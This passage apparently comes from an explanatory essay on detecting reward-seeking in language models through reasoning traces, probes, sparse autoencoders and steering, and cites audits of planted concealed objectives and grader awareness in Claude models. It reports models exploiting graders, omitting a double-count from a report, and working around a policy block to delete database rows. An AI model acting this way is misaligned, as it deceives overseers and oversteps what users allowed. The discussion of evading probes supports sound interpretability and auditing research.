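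TRACE can give misleading results on easy questions, because a model that already knows the answer also needs little reasoning. It works less well on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer by guessing. If the original model was already cheating, the threshold will be too high. The researchers expect that a developer who penalised high scores in training would teach the model to hide its shortcuts by revealing the answer only at the end. TRACE could also miss a loophole that takes as much reasoning to exploit as the task takes to solve. When the researchers hid the answer behind some arithmetic, though, the model had to work it out in the trace, where a reader could more easily catch the cheating.

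TRACE can show that a model took a shortcut its reasoning trace doesn't mention, but it doesn't show why. A model may copy the ID because it pursues the reward, or because it takes the ID for a hint the user meant it to use. To find out which, a researcher would have to tell the model that the ID is not a hint and see whether the model still copies it. She would then face the same problem as with o3.

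## Can the model's internal activity settle the question?

A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its output. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token, and they might show what the model estimated before it answered and whether it acted on that estimate. Researchers have found signs that models represent their graders without mentioning them, and have changed some behaviour by suppressing the related activations. But this work hasn't yet shown whether a frontier model pursues a proxy or pursues the right goal badly.

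### Reading and changing activations

A probe reads one property from the activations, such as whether the model represents a task as graded. A simple way to build one is to average the activations on prompts that mention grading, then subtract the average on matching prompts that don't. The difference is a direction in activation space. If the activations on another task point in a similar direction, the probe registers grading, even if the model's output never mentions it.

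The researcher has to choose a probe's property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data, can suggest properties she hadn't thought of. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and describes each set of activations as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

in which nearly all the weights f are zero. Someone then has to name each direction, or feature, usually by reading the texts on which its weight is highest. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations directly into short phrases, though it sometimes makes things up.

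These tools show only what a model represents, but steering tests whether a representation affects behaviour. While the model writes, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the representation and a negative α weakens it. If weakening the representation of a grader changes the answer, that representation probably helped produce the original answer.

### What would a clear answer look like?

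In the earlier example, a patient thinks his chest pain is stress, and the model agrees with him. The researcher would look in the activations for the model's estimate of how much its answer helps the patient and its prediction of how much he will like it. She would then change each one by steering.

| Fault | Model's estimate of how much the answer helps | If she changes that estimate | If she changes the predicted approval |
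| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibration | Too high | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Proxy pursuit | Correctly low | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |

Settling the question requires the model's internal estimate of how much its answer helps, not just its diagnosis. A model may correctly represent that chest pain needs a doctor and still overestimate how much reassurance helps a worried man. Evidence that the model represents its answer as medically wrong therefore doesn't establish that it is pursuing a proxy.

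The network may also contain an estimate that doesn't guide its behaviour, like the critic's estimate in CoinRun, so she needs the steering results as well as the reading.

### Audits of planted behaviour

Researchers have mostly tested these tools on the easier problem of finding a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Four teams that didn't know the objective then looked for it with auditing tools, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Marks and colleagues could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective, but nobody has a known objective to check answers against for a released model.

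People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to audit. They trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or deferring to users who are wrong, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained it not to confess, also in one of two ways. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

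| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text that the model continues, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The user's side of a conversation, written by the model from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Many varied first words that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. The five that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. On one model that planted test answers in its code, they revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what it meant, though a more capable auditor might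 have.

Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A researcher who steered a frontier model towards honesty and asked whether it wanted approval could get a false confession in the same way.

AuditBench also can't check a diagnosis of why a model behaves as it does, because its answer key records that a model defers to users but not the reason. A model trained on conversations in which an assistant always defers may have learned to please users, or it may have learned that users are usually right.

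Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that emerges over a long training run might be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a model that has a planted behaviour with the original model, partly to check that it has kept its general abilities. According to that paper's survey of earlier work, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the target behaviour, but not whether its activations still looked natural.

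### Grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

Developers have also used these tools on models in which nobody planted anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for grader awareness, meaning signs that the model was representing a grader or a marking scheme. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning and took the activations at 50 random tokens in each. A natural language autoencoder translated the activations into phrases, and a Claude model judged whether each phrase concerned a grader. The search found grader awareness that the prompt hadn't suggested and the model hadn't put into words in about 5% of episodes.

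A second judgement found that the model seemed to be exploiting the grader in 0.5% of all episodes. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so it doesn't mean that the model seemed to exploit the grader in a tenth of the episodes that make up the 5%.

Anthropic calls the method preliminary and doesn't trust it for precise rates. The 5% could be too low because the method samples so few tokens. If a model represents a grader at 1% of the tokens in an episode, 50 random tokens will include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. Small errors could also make the figure too high. Suppose the method wrongly reports a grader in one phrase out of 1,000, and one such phrase is enough to flag an episode. With 50 phrases per episode, it would flag 4.9% of episodes even if the model never represented a grader. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence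 that the tool isn't just hallucinating the awareness.

### A steering result from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, goes further by testing whether grader awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic ran the experiments on a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that the results could differ significantly between the two.

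Anthropic first sorted its coding environments by the risk that a model would exploit their AI graders. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk environments and increased there during training. In most cases, the model represented a grader but didn't seem to act on it. Awareness that looked exploitative occurred almost only in the high-risk environments. The Claude model that made the final judgement had seen a summary of each environment, which may have influenced it. But probes showed the same pattern without access to the summaries. Anthropic built these probes by contrasting the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with versions that mentioned training or grading.

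Anthropic failed to find grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. It suspects that the autoencoders lacked the right features or that its way of interpreting the features was inadequate. A researcher who had used only this tool might have concluded that the model wasn't representing graders.

Anthropic then steered against grader awareness in a sample of the high-risk environments and counted how often the model flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. All three became less common, and the model's reward for behaviour in those environments fell. The reward fell most when Anthropic steered against the direction most specific to exploiting an AI judge's taste in style. The steering was weak enough to do negligible damage to the model's output, so general confusion is unlikely to explain these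 changes.

This is good evidence that representing a grader helped to cause the habits, but it is consistent with both faults. Using steering to weaken the model's representation of the grader would make it drop the remarks whether it pursues the grader's approval or pursues the goal of helping users and uses the grader as a guide to what they like. To tell these apart, Anthropic would need to know whether the model also represented the remarks as useless to users.

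In a slightly more informative experiment, Anthropic rewrote some of the training prompts to look more like real use, and the habits became less common. A model that had learned to treat these remarks as valuable to users should have kept making them when the prompts looked like real use, so the decrease is some evidence of proxy pursuit. However, the edits reduced grader awareness only modestly. Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also affect the habits, and any of those could explain the decrease.

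The effects were mostly on presentation. Anthropic noticed little change in the content of the solutions, though it didn't measure this, and saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. It didn't run the opposite experiment, strengthening grader awareness to see whether cheating increased.

Højmark and colleagues describe the findings on both Claude models as grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. Reward-seeking also requires that a model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

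### Cases that resemble one fault or the other

The system cards also describe individual transcripts in which the activations seem to show one fault or the other. Two look like proxy pursuit. When a user objected to a correct claim, Opus 4.8 abandoned it and agreed with the user, and a feature labelled "not legitimate" became active. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit of expenses in which two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model planned to include both and note the overlap. At the same point, the translated activations included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

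Two other cases look like miscalibration. In one, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a knowledge base exhaustively, and it stopped after one search. Its translated activations suggested that it thought it was running out of tokens, although a counter showed 2.43 million left. In the other, Opus 5 worked around a policy block to delete rows in a live database. Just before it acted, its activations suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, though the user had not.

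The evidence is thin in all four cases. Anthropic's investigators started from transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning, so the cases don't show how common either fault is. Anthropic also took most of the activations in its Opus 5 analysis from an early version of that model.

The translations may also describe an action without explaining it. Stopping a search early looks like the behaviour of an agent that is short of tokens, so the tool might produce a phrase about tokens whatever the real reason was. Anthropic cautions in the Mythos 5 card that a translation by itself shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. In one case from the card, Mythos 5 stopped partway through a harmful answer that a tester had begun for it, and its activations suggested that it suspected a test. Anthropic couldn't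 determine whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

### Probes that measure two things at once

To diagnose the model in the chest pain example, the researcher needs a probe that detects helpfulness and ignores approval. Her training examples make this difficult, because helpful answers are usually also the ones people like. Suppose she has perfect labels that divide answers into helpful and unhelpful ones, and she builds a probe by subtracting average activations. Let r be the correlation between helpfulness and approval, with both scaled to variance 1. If the helpful group is 1 unit higher in helpfulness, it will be about r units higher in approval. Even if the model represents the two along separate directions, the probe's reading will be proportional to

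helpfulness + r × approval.

Suppose the model correctly represents a flattering answer as unhelpful (−1) but very welcome (+2). If r is 0.8, the probe reads −1 + (0.8 × 2) = 0.6. The researcher would conclude that the model overestimates how helpful its answer is, and would mistake a model that pursues approval for a miscalibrated one.

She could fit the probe by regression instead, which can separate the two directions if the labels are perfect. But errors in the labels would give approval a false weight, just as errors in quality ratings gave one to length. She could also train the probe on pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness but not in approval, though she would have to write such pairs.

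Different measures of the same concept can also give different results. Anthropic used probes, translated activations and follow-up questions to measure how much Mythos 5 suspected it was being tested. The three measures were only weakly correlated. Anthropic says each may capture a different aspect of the suspicion, or the measurements may be noisy or flawed.

### Steering that changes too much

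Steering has the same problem when two representations overlap. Suppose the directions for approval and helpfulness have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting 10 units along the approval direction then also subtracts 6 units along the helpfulness direction. If the model stops flattering the patient, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible.

Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept being steered. In Opus 4.8, Anthropic weakened three directions related to being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately in simulated audits. As a control, it weakened directions taken from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Weakening these also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less. The steering also degraded the model's output, severely for one control. The larger effect of the test-related directions probably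 came partly from their meaning, but it is hard to say how much.

In the scenarios where misbehaviour rose most, the model's reasoning often contained a concern that its final answer did not reflect. The steering itself may have broken the link between the reasoning and the answer. A researcher who didn't know about the steering might instead think the model was overriding a correct estimate, as she would expect if it were pursuing a proxy.

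### Who can look inside?

Anyone with enough computing power can use these methods on a model with public weights, such as Llama 3.3 or gpt-oss-120b. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, so outsiders can practise finding planted behaviours. For a closed model, only the developer and any partners it chooses can read the activations. Showing that grader awareness grew during training also required intermediate copies of the model and records of its training episodes, which developers rarely publish even when they release the weights.

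Outsiders therefore can't check most of what the system cards report about Claude. Claude models also did much of the judging in these studies, so the auditor may share blind spots with the model it audits. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that its probes revealed, but never used the probes' scores directly as a training signal for Mythos 5. Training a model to lower those scores might only teach it to represent graders in a form the probes miss.
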